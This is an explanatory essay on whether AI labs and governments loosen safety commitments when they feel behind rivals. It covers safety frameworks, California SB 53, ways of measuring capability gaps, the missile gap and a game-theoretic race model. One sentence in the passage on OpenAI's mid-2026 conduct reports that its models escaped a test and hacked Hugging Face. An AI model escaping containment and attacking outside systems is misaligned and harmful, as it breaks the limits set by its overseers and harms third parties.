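# Do AI labs and governments loosen safety commitments when they believe they are falling behind?

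## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete with one another, and so do the countries where they work. Most of the leading companies have published promises about how they will test their models, guard them against theft and withhold them if they prove too dangerous. Some governments now have laws on the same subjects. A common claim is that labs and governments relax their safety rules when they think they are losing and tighten them when they think they are ahead.

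If the claim is right, news of a rival's breakthrough is a hazard, because whoever has fallen behind will respond by loosening their safety commitments. There would also be a safety case for keeping a careful lab or country well in front. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, argues for an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China partly for this reason. But people who make the claim often don't say clearly who is behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready, and Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, described AI companies as loosening their guardrails "in the race to be first". Anthropic was at or near the front of that race, so it is unclear whether its decision is evidence for or against the claim.

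### Two halves that can come apart

The claim is that AI labs and governments loosen safety commitments when they believe they are falling behind. An actor's perceived standing is what it believes about its position relative to its rivals, whether or not the belief is correct. A leader is ahead in capability, a trailing actor is behind, and the lead is the distance between them, usually measured in months of progress or points on a benchmark (a standard test). A safety commitment is a published promise or legal rule that limits how a developer trains, tests, secures or releases AI. A change loosens a commitment if it lets the actor do something the earlier version forbade, and tightens it if it forbids something the earlier version allowed.

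Labs might loosen their standards when they fall behind without tightening them when they are ahead. If they dropped a test whenever a rival overtook them and never brought it back after retaking the lead, standards would fall each time the lead changed hands. It could also be that leaders use a comfortable lead to do extra testing, while trailing labs keep their promises because breaking them would not close the gap. A policy of helping a careful lab stay ahead adds safety only if leaders do use their lead this way, and evidence about how labs act when they are behind cannot establish that.

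### Frontier labs and their promises

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability level of the time. Governments define frontier models differently. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can meet either definition and still be behind its rivals.

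Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a published policy that matches dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The core of a typical framework is an if-then rule. The lab names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and tests its models for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must add safeguards, such as better protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) or filters on what users can get from it.

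A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quoted it in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Keeping such a promise requires almost no sacrifice while a lab's models are far below the threshold, but a great deal once they get close.

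These promises are voluntary, and those who made them can rewrite them. The sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But the commitments also allow the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided they explain why in public. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

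California law still leaves AI labs room to loosen their safety commitments. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and not make materially false statements about its compliance. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. But the developer writes the framework and can loosen it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to check what they say. So a California lab may face a penalty for breaking its pause commitment, but probably not if it first deletes the commitment and explains why. This may change, as the Governor of California announced next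 steps on mandatory safety standards in November 2026, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*.

### Other things that could produce the same pattern

Three rival explanations would each produce some of the cases that people cite for the claim.

One view is that a close race makes everyone loosen their safety commitments, including the leader. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, has defined competitive pressure as how much an actor's chance of winning rises with each extra unit of effort, if the rival's effort stays the same. The pressure is low for an actor very far ahead or very far behind, because more effort hardly changes the outcome, but it can be high between near-equals. On this account, an actor hopelessly behind has no more reason to cut corners than one far ahead. Anthropic's paper on China in effect takes this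 view. It warns that if Chinese labs draw close or level, firms in both countries will feel pressure to skip safety measures before release, and that governments may hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind", which is mostly a fear of actors who are ahead or level.

Actors may also copy their rivals whatever their own position in the race. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Copying can also weaken commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from seven outside reviewers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited what competitors do. Imitation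 could explain why four labs in different positions moved the same way, but so could a shared change in the political climate.

Alternatively, competitive position may hardly matter, and safety commitments may change mainly because of politics, incidents or approaching danger thresholds. OpenAI's actions in mid-2026, for example, can be explained without a change in its rank. In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

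Commitments tied to capability thresholds can produce misleading evidence. The most capable models reach the thresholds first, so leading labs are the first to learn how burdensome their commitments are. A leader that loosens a commitment at that point looks like a counterexample to the claim, but it may have been responding to the burden rather than to its rank.

| Explanation | Actor far behind | Actor far ahead | Actors nearly level | When changes should come |
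|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived standing | Loosens | Tightens | The one that feels behind loosens, the one that feels ahead tightens | After news about who is ahead |
| Close race | Little pressure to change | Little pressure to change | All loosen | When the lead shrinks |
| Copying | Follows rivals | Follows rivals | Follow each other | After a rival's change |
| Politics, incidents, thresholds | No link to rank | No link to rank | No link to rank | After an election, an accident or a worrying test result |

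A lab that is slightly behind and loosens its commitments fits both of the first two rows, so it does little to show which explanation is right. Many of the well-known cases are of this kind. Narrow leaders and distant laggards are more useful, because the two explanations predict different behavior for them.

### How to judge a change

The first step is to compare the old text with the new. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) does this for the safety frameworks of seven companies, coding 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. It classifies each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or new. It counts a change as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is ("must" versus "may"), what the company discloses, or what follows from a bad result.

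Company announcements are a poor substitute for this work. Where a company had published an account of its revision, a reader of the account could not fully identify 64% of the material changes, and 30% did not appear in it at all. Weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings (70% against 52%). For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI-driven research used to mention a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The company replaced it with one that mentions only "historical rates", and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

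Zhu's count also supplies a base rate. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them, and weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve pairs. So it means little, taken alone, that some trailing lab loosened its framework: when labs revise an old promise they mostly weaken it. The claim needs trailing labs to loosen more than leaders do. (The coding has a limit. Language models did much of it under one author's supervision, and no second person coded independently, though other models that repeated a sample found the same direction.)

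A revision usually weakens some commitments and strengthens or adds others. Zhu's 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, and with those included, weakenings are slightly under half of all material changes. Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. It dropped the promise to pause and added a commitment to publish a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more than it weakened, yet Meta is on the Future of Life Institute's list of labs that retreated from pause pledges. Because a raw count gives a promise to stop training the same weight as a promise to update a web page, it is better to report whether each commitment was weakened or strengthened, and to give the most weight to those that can stop a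 model.

A policy that allows a lab to pause development does not commit it to pausing. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified on its policy's version-history page that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). This did not tighten the policy, because the company could always have paused.

Conduct needs to be recorded separately from written commitments, because a lab can cut its testing from weeks to days, or release a model without the safety report it promised, without changing its framework. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), who scored twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, caution that the reverse can also happen, with a company strengthening its internal processes while it simplifies the public document. OpenAI tightened its conduct when it paused training after the breach, whatever its framework said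 at the time. Sometimes a lab misses a commitment first and then relaxes the text. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company's reason, that rushing makes tests worse, may well be right, but the longer interval still loosens the commitment.

Finally, a lab or government must have believed it was ahead or behind before it changed its safety commitments. SB 53 doesn't clearly show this order. It opens with a finding that California "is leading the world" in AI innovation and research, and then imposes new duties on developers, which fits the half of the claim about leaders. But the legislature adopted the finding and the duties in the same vote, and politicians say such things about their home state in most circumstances. A statement about rank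 made months earlier, for some other purpose, would be better evidence.

### Prediction, cause and stated reasons

Even if labs that believe they are behind consistently loosen their commitments more often, that would not show that the belief causes the loosening. The belief predicts loosening if someone who knew which labs felt behind could guess better than chance which would loosen next. It causes loosening if the same lab, with everything else unchanged, would have kept its promise had it believed it was ahead. For example, a lab that runs short of money may fall behind and also cut its safety staff. Its perceived standing would then predict the cuts without causing them, and convincing the lab that it was ahead would not reverse them.

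The reasons actors give for loosening a commitment may not be enough to establish why they did it. Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0 of its policy: its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the most capable models would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. It did not cite falling behind. Yet the new policy promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", which suggests that competition mattered. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the US Defense Department at the time, which may also have influenced the change.

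Stated reasons are still evidence, because actors know things about their own decisions that outsiders do not. But actors may also tailor their reasons to an audience. "Our rivals forced us" sounds better than "it was expensive", while a company that is raising money will not want to say that it is losing. Anthropic's warning about neck-and-neck races appears in a paper that asks for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and it supports that request. These incentives don't make the reasons false, but a reason deserves more weight if it was awkward to admit, and more still if later conduct supports it. If a lab said it had loosened a rule because a rival had pulled ahead, and then restored the rule on regaining the lead, that would be good evidence for both parts of the claim.

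## How labs and governments judge who is ahead

Outsiders have to infer what a lab's executives believe about their rivals from the information those beliefs probably rest on, such as test scores, sales and chips. In late 2026 these measures pointed to different leaders, so well-informed people could disagree about who was ahead, and anyone could choose the measure that best supported their argument.

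### Test scores, and gaps in months

Most discussion of who is ahead relies on benchmark indices, which combine many tests into one score. Analysts can convert a gap in scores into a lag in time by counting the days since the leader's models first reached the trailing model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the top proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. When Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, the lag was 64 days. It grew even though Kimi had not got worse, because a lag measured this way increases by a day every day until the trailing lab releases a better model.

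Other methods give different estimates of the gap. Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the analyst has to choose what to compare. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three options. The analyst can compare the trailing model with the nearest earlier model that scored above it, which makes the gap look short, or with the nearest one that scored below it, which makes the gap look long. The third option is to fit trend lines to both sides. On the research group Epoch AI's index, with data to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026 at four months.

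The choice of tests matters even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's published results, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it matched one released eight months earlier. V4 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics competition, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating programs between programming languages. CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, even though a US agency might like to find a large American lead, because CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results and developers can't train for tests they have never seen.

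Other measures express the gap as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found Anthropic's top model led the Chinese ones by only 2.7% in March 2026 and declared the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg's research arm put the average gap over roughly the same year at 10% to 15%, falling to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the figure in the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was around 3%, "the lowest on record", although Stanford had published a lower one six months earlier. None of these percentages measures how long the trailing side would need to catch up.

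Even a steady trend on one index can mislead. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag of open-weight models on a popular index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe this forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months over the same period. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's measure, which uses a different index from the same testing firm.

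Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single trend line is the wrong way to measure the gap between frontier labs and others, because the gap moves in cycles. In their account, a frontier lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up, twice as fast in each new cycle. If this account is right, how far behind a lab thinks it is depends partly on when in the cycle it looks.

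Gaps between the leading US labs are smaller and harder to measure. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. At that rate, the four points between Google DeepMind and Anthropic equal three or four months of progress. But the margins of error overlapped, so the index could not show which of the three companies was ahead.

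Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In May, Anthropic had said only that American systems were "at least several months ahead" and that such estimates were uncertain.

### Revenue and chips

Labs also compete for customers, and the lab with the most resources may not lead in sales. OpenAI has about 35% more computing power than Anthropic, according to Huxiu's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Yet during 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in what businesses spend on access to models, and then in annualised revenue, with Anthropic's passing $65 billion in July. An OpenAI executive could therefore judge the company to be ahead or behind depending on the measure. Revenue partly reflects capability. Amodei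 told the newsletter ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounts for 80% to 90% of how much it matters as a competitor. Revenue also depends on price, a sales force, and whether customers trust the supplier.

Comparing countries by their chips gives a very different result from comparing them by test scores. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI computing power, and describes this as a lead of several years, compared with a lead of a few months in research. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

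These numbers support opposite policies. An official who looks at the benchmarks sees a close race and may worry that any new safety rule will lose it. Parrack looks at the chips and concludes that the US has room to slow down. Parrack estimates that a US lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart can do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could give up some of its lead and still win it back. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei has come to a similar view, that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

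### Models that rivals cannot see

Public rankings cover only released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. A lab knows how good its own unreleased models are but can only guess about its rivals'. If two labs each compare their own unreleased model with the other's released one, both can believe they are ahead. If each instead assumes the other has a stronger model it hasn't released, both can believe they are behind.

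Secrecy also makes comparisons between countries less reliable than they look. Many estimates of China's lag measure the lag of open-weight models, because most of the best open-weight models came from China. According to Anthropic's paper, Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If so, estimates based on open-weight models will increasingly overstate how far behind China is.

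### Who gains from a claim of falling behind

A company may say it is losing ground because the claim is useful. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told a US Senate committee that Chinese labs were copying American models to stay "right on our heels". Chhabra also stressed that China lagged meaningfully only on computing power, which export controls restrict. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic again asked for tighter controls in July 2026 and warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap.

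Most measures did show the gap shrinking that year, which supports the warning. But the request is most persuasive when the gap is small enough to alarm people and large enough to be worth defending.

OpenAI has used the same kind of claim to ask for lighter rules. In March 2025 it told the White House that DeepSeek's progress showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and in the same submission it asked for relief from state AI laws. Around that time Amodei, who wanted some regulation, conceded to ChinaTalk that the argument "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead" was "absolutely correct". He proposed export controls as the way around that problem.

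Lobbying against a competitor doesn't prove that a company is worried about losing, because a company may want the government to remove a cheap competitor even if it is confident of winning. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, argued that US labs must be "clearly worried" because their chief executives would not otherwise lobby against open-weight models. Mozilla also has a stake in the matter because it campaigns for open AI.

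Some critics object to describing AI competition as a race. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. It also asks how a small lead in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs about China on faith and ignoring evidence against them. Anthropic concedes that the word "race" can mislead, because there is no finish line.

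Another objection is that safety rules would barely slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the best-known American bills would apply only to the largest companies, which would have to do things like publish the document describing how their models should behave. A government that correctly judges the race to be close could therefore still be mistaken in thinking it must choose between safety and winning.

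tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make what I would call the most useful of these criticisms for policy.

Part of China's AI capability comes from the US, through smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and might slow down too. The current gap between the two countries, measured in months, is therefore a poor guide to how much of its lead the US would lose by being more cautious.

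### The missile gap

The best-documented case of a false belief about who was ahead comes from the Cold War. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A committee advising President Eisenhower warned in November that Soviet missiles could soon threaten America's bombers on the ground. Politicians and journalists began to talk of a "missile gap". US intelligence had photographs of only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts estimated how many missiles the country could build, and their estimates were far too high.

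| Date of US intelligence estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected or believed operational |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number, September 1961 | About 4 |

The US had dozens of ICBMs by then, so there was a gap, but in America's favor.

Secrecy and self-interest both contributed to the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. In June 1961, by contrast, the Army and Navy thought the Soviets had only a few missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Eisenhower doubted it existed, partly because spy planes had not found the missiles, but he would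 not reveal what the secret flights had shown.

The belief that the US was behind in missiles helped drive policy. Eisenhower's government sped up its missile programs after Sputnik, and in March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. By then his own defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that there was no gap. Satellite photographs confirmed this in September, but the build-up continued until the US had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so the belief cannot have been the only cause. This case shows how a government can come to believe it is behind, but because it concerns weapons spending rather than safety rules, it does not show that such a belief makes a government loosen safeguards.

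### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. In the popular account, as DW tells it, China suddenly went from as much as five years behind to a few months behind.

The measured gap moved much less. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release, counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139 and OpenAI's o1, released the month before, scored 143, a gap of about three months at the usual rate of progress. The average Chinese lag was seven months, so R1 was unusually close to the frontier, but it wasn't ahead. R1 did best on Stanford's measure, where it briefly matched the best American model in February. Cloutier and colleagues claim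 that nobody did economically valuable work with R1.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that people were "way overreacting" to R1. He said the cost of a given level of AI had been falling about fourfold a year, and R1 was roughly on that trend. In his account, the new development was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build near-frontier models. He had an obvious reason to play down a competitor, but the later measurements mostly support his account. Many of the people who were shocked had not been following Chinese AI, so they learned of a year or more of progress all at once. Labs and governments changed some of their policies in the following months, and they may have been reacting more to the shock than to the actual gap between American and Chinese models.

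After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, and that this lead might have disappeared. Kimi had beaten the best American models in a test of building web interfaces. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* quoted the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

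Others who looked at a wider range of abilities disagreed. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. Raschka's measure gives 95 days. In cybersecurity, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models. But UK AISI estimated that earlier Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported.

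### Choosing a measure of perceived standing

The best evidence of where a lab or government thought it ranked is a statement it made before the safety decision and for some other purpose. For example, internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit are better evidence than testimony to a committee that controls export rules. Such records are rare, so most cases will need other evidence.

| Indicator | What it can show | Main weakness |
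|---|---|---|
| Earlier private statements | What decision-makers believed | Few become public, and often years later |
| Public statements | What an actor wanted others to believe, and sometimes its real view | Speakers often want money, chip controls or lighter rules |
| Surprise releases (R1, Kimi K3) | The date when many beliefs shifted | They hit every rival at once, along with other news |
| Benchmark indices | What anyone could have known at the time | They miss unreleased models, and US labs are often too close to rank |
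| Revenue and market share | Whether a lab was losing customers | Price and sales effort matter as well as capability |
| Computing power | Who has the means to lead later | It measures capacity, as the early missile estimates did |

Surprise releases look like the most promising substitute, because a lab's safety policy does not cause its rival's breakthrough. But DeepSeek's R1 came out on the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, so any American policy that changed soon afterwards has at least two possible explanations. A surprise release also makes the race closer for everyone, so it is hard to tell whether a lab reacted to its own rank or to the closer race.

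Benchmark indices are better evidence of whether a lab believed it was behind when the lab was far behind than when it was at the front. A company a year behind on every index almost certainly knows it. But scores for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are often within each other's margins of error, so an index can't show what their executives thought. A claim that one of these labs felt behind needs a dated statement to support it.

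## The basic race model: safety depends on the size of the lead

A lab that believes it is behind must decide whether cutting safety would help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision as a simple game, and most later work on AI races builds on the model or disputes it. In the game, the winner's safety depends on the size of its lead, so a team can stay in first place and still cut its precautions sharply as its lead shrinks.

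### How the game works

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner gets to run its AI, so the losers' precautions don't directly affect the danger.

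A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a firm regards a rival's safe victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

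Even a ruthless team wants some safety in this game, because winning with no safety (s = 0) guarantees a disaster and gains the team nothing. A note in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on AI, explains that a team would often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a prize worth having.

### When everyone can see the lead

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so that taking fewer precautions more than makes up for its weaker capability.

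If it overtakes with safety just under s − Δ, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the trailing team can expect s(1 − e). It is indifferent between the two when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as e. Taking more precautions than this would let the trailing team gain by overtaking, and taking fewer would add risk without improving the leader's chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

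With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. It wins, but there is an 80% chance of disaster. To overtake, the trailing team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.1, for a payoff of about 0.1. It would gain nothing by doing so, because losing also gives it 0.1, half of the leader's safety level. With a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses full safety.

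Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach such low levels in small steps. If both began with full precautions, the trailing team could win by cutting its precautions to just below 0.9. The leader would retake first place with a small cut, and the two would go on undercutting each other until the leader was at 0.2 and the trailing team at 0.1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own level of precautions.

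The trailing team's level is the leader's multiplied by 1 − e. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same two formulas as a special case of a more general model.

| Enmity (e) | Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety | Trailing team's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
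| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

### What a shrinking lead does

This gives some support to the common claim about AI races, since the trailing team always takes fewer precautions than the leader. But the size of the lead can matter much more than who holds it. With e = 0.5, a lab that goes from 0.1 ahead to 0.1 behind cuts its safety from 0.2 to 0.1. A lab that stays in front while its lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts its safety from 1 to 0.2, a cut eight times as large.

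Contrary to the common claim, a team that falls further behind may become more careful. If the trailing team's deficit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, its safety rises from 0.1 to 0.4, because overtaking would require giving up more safety and losing is less bad when the leader has room to be careful. This depends on moderate enmity. At e = 1, the trailing team takes no precautions however far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of technology races between states, has a similar result, in which a laggard that is not very capable holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up.

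The model also helps to interpret leads measured in months. Taking full precautions instead of none lowers a team's score by one unit, so a lead of 0.1 offsets a tenth of that loss. If full safety would delay a lab by ten months, a one-month lead is 0.1, and with e = 0.5 the lab needs a five-month lead to be fully safe. If the delay is only two months, a one-month lead is enough at the same e. Two officials who agree that China is seven months behind could therefore disagree about whether the race is dangerously close, because they disagree about how much safety slows a lab down.

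The leader chooses its safety level based on how large it believes its lead is. If its true lead is 0.4 but it thinks the lead is 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of the 0.8 that its true lead allows. A mistake like the missile gap could therefore make a leader take risks that the competition didn't require.

The model supports the policy of keeping a careful lab well ahead, but partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader can use its lead only for safety. A real lab could use the time to sign up customers or extend its lead. Anthropic's promise to delay development only while it has a significant lead follows the model's logic, but the model can't show that a lab with such a lead would keep the promise.

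### A promise the leader cannot take back

The leader in the first row of the table wins the race, but its expected payoff is only 0.2. If it could irrevocably commit to full safety before the trailing team chose, the trailing team would win with a safety level of just under 0.9. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about 10%, and the leader's expected payoff would rise to about 0.45, even though it lost the race.

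But the leader would want to break its promise. Once the trailing team had settled on 0.9, the leader could win with only a tiny cut from full safety, and the teams would start undercutting each other again. A safety framework that a company can rewrite whenever it likes does not solve this problem.

A rule that held both teams to full safety would give the leader 1 and the trailing team 0.5, so both would prefer it to the unregulated race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) If one firm in this model can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita said in *Competition may push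 AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that companies may therefore ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest.

### Enmity and the number of rivals

Because safety is Δ/e, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety until it reaches the cap of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Bova and colleagues study another method, a "windfall clause", in which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Firms then lose less when a rival wins, because some of the winner's money goes to things they also value. By their formulas, if firms with an enmity of 0.5 pledged half the prize to causes they valued 60% as much as the money, their effective enmity would fall to about 0.31. A firm leading by 0.1 would then choose a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2.

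The number of teams does not appear in Δ/e, so adding a competitor far behind the top two does not change the risk. Adding teams raises the risk only by making it more likely that one of them is close to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The average lead is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. If µ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

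Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that risk rises with the number of firms, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

### When capabilities are hidden

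Armstrong and colleagues also solve a private-information version of the game, in which each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With n teams, a team of capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, while weak teams choose less safety because that gives them their best chance.

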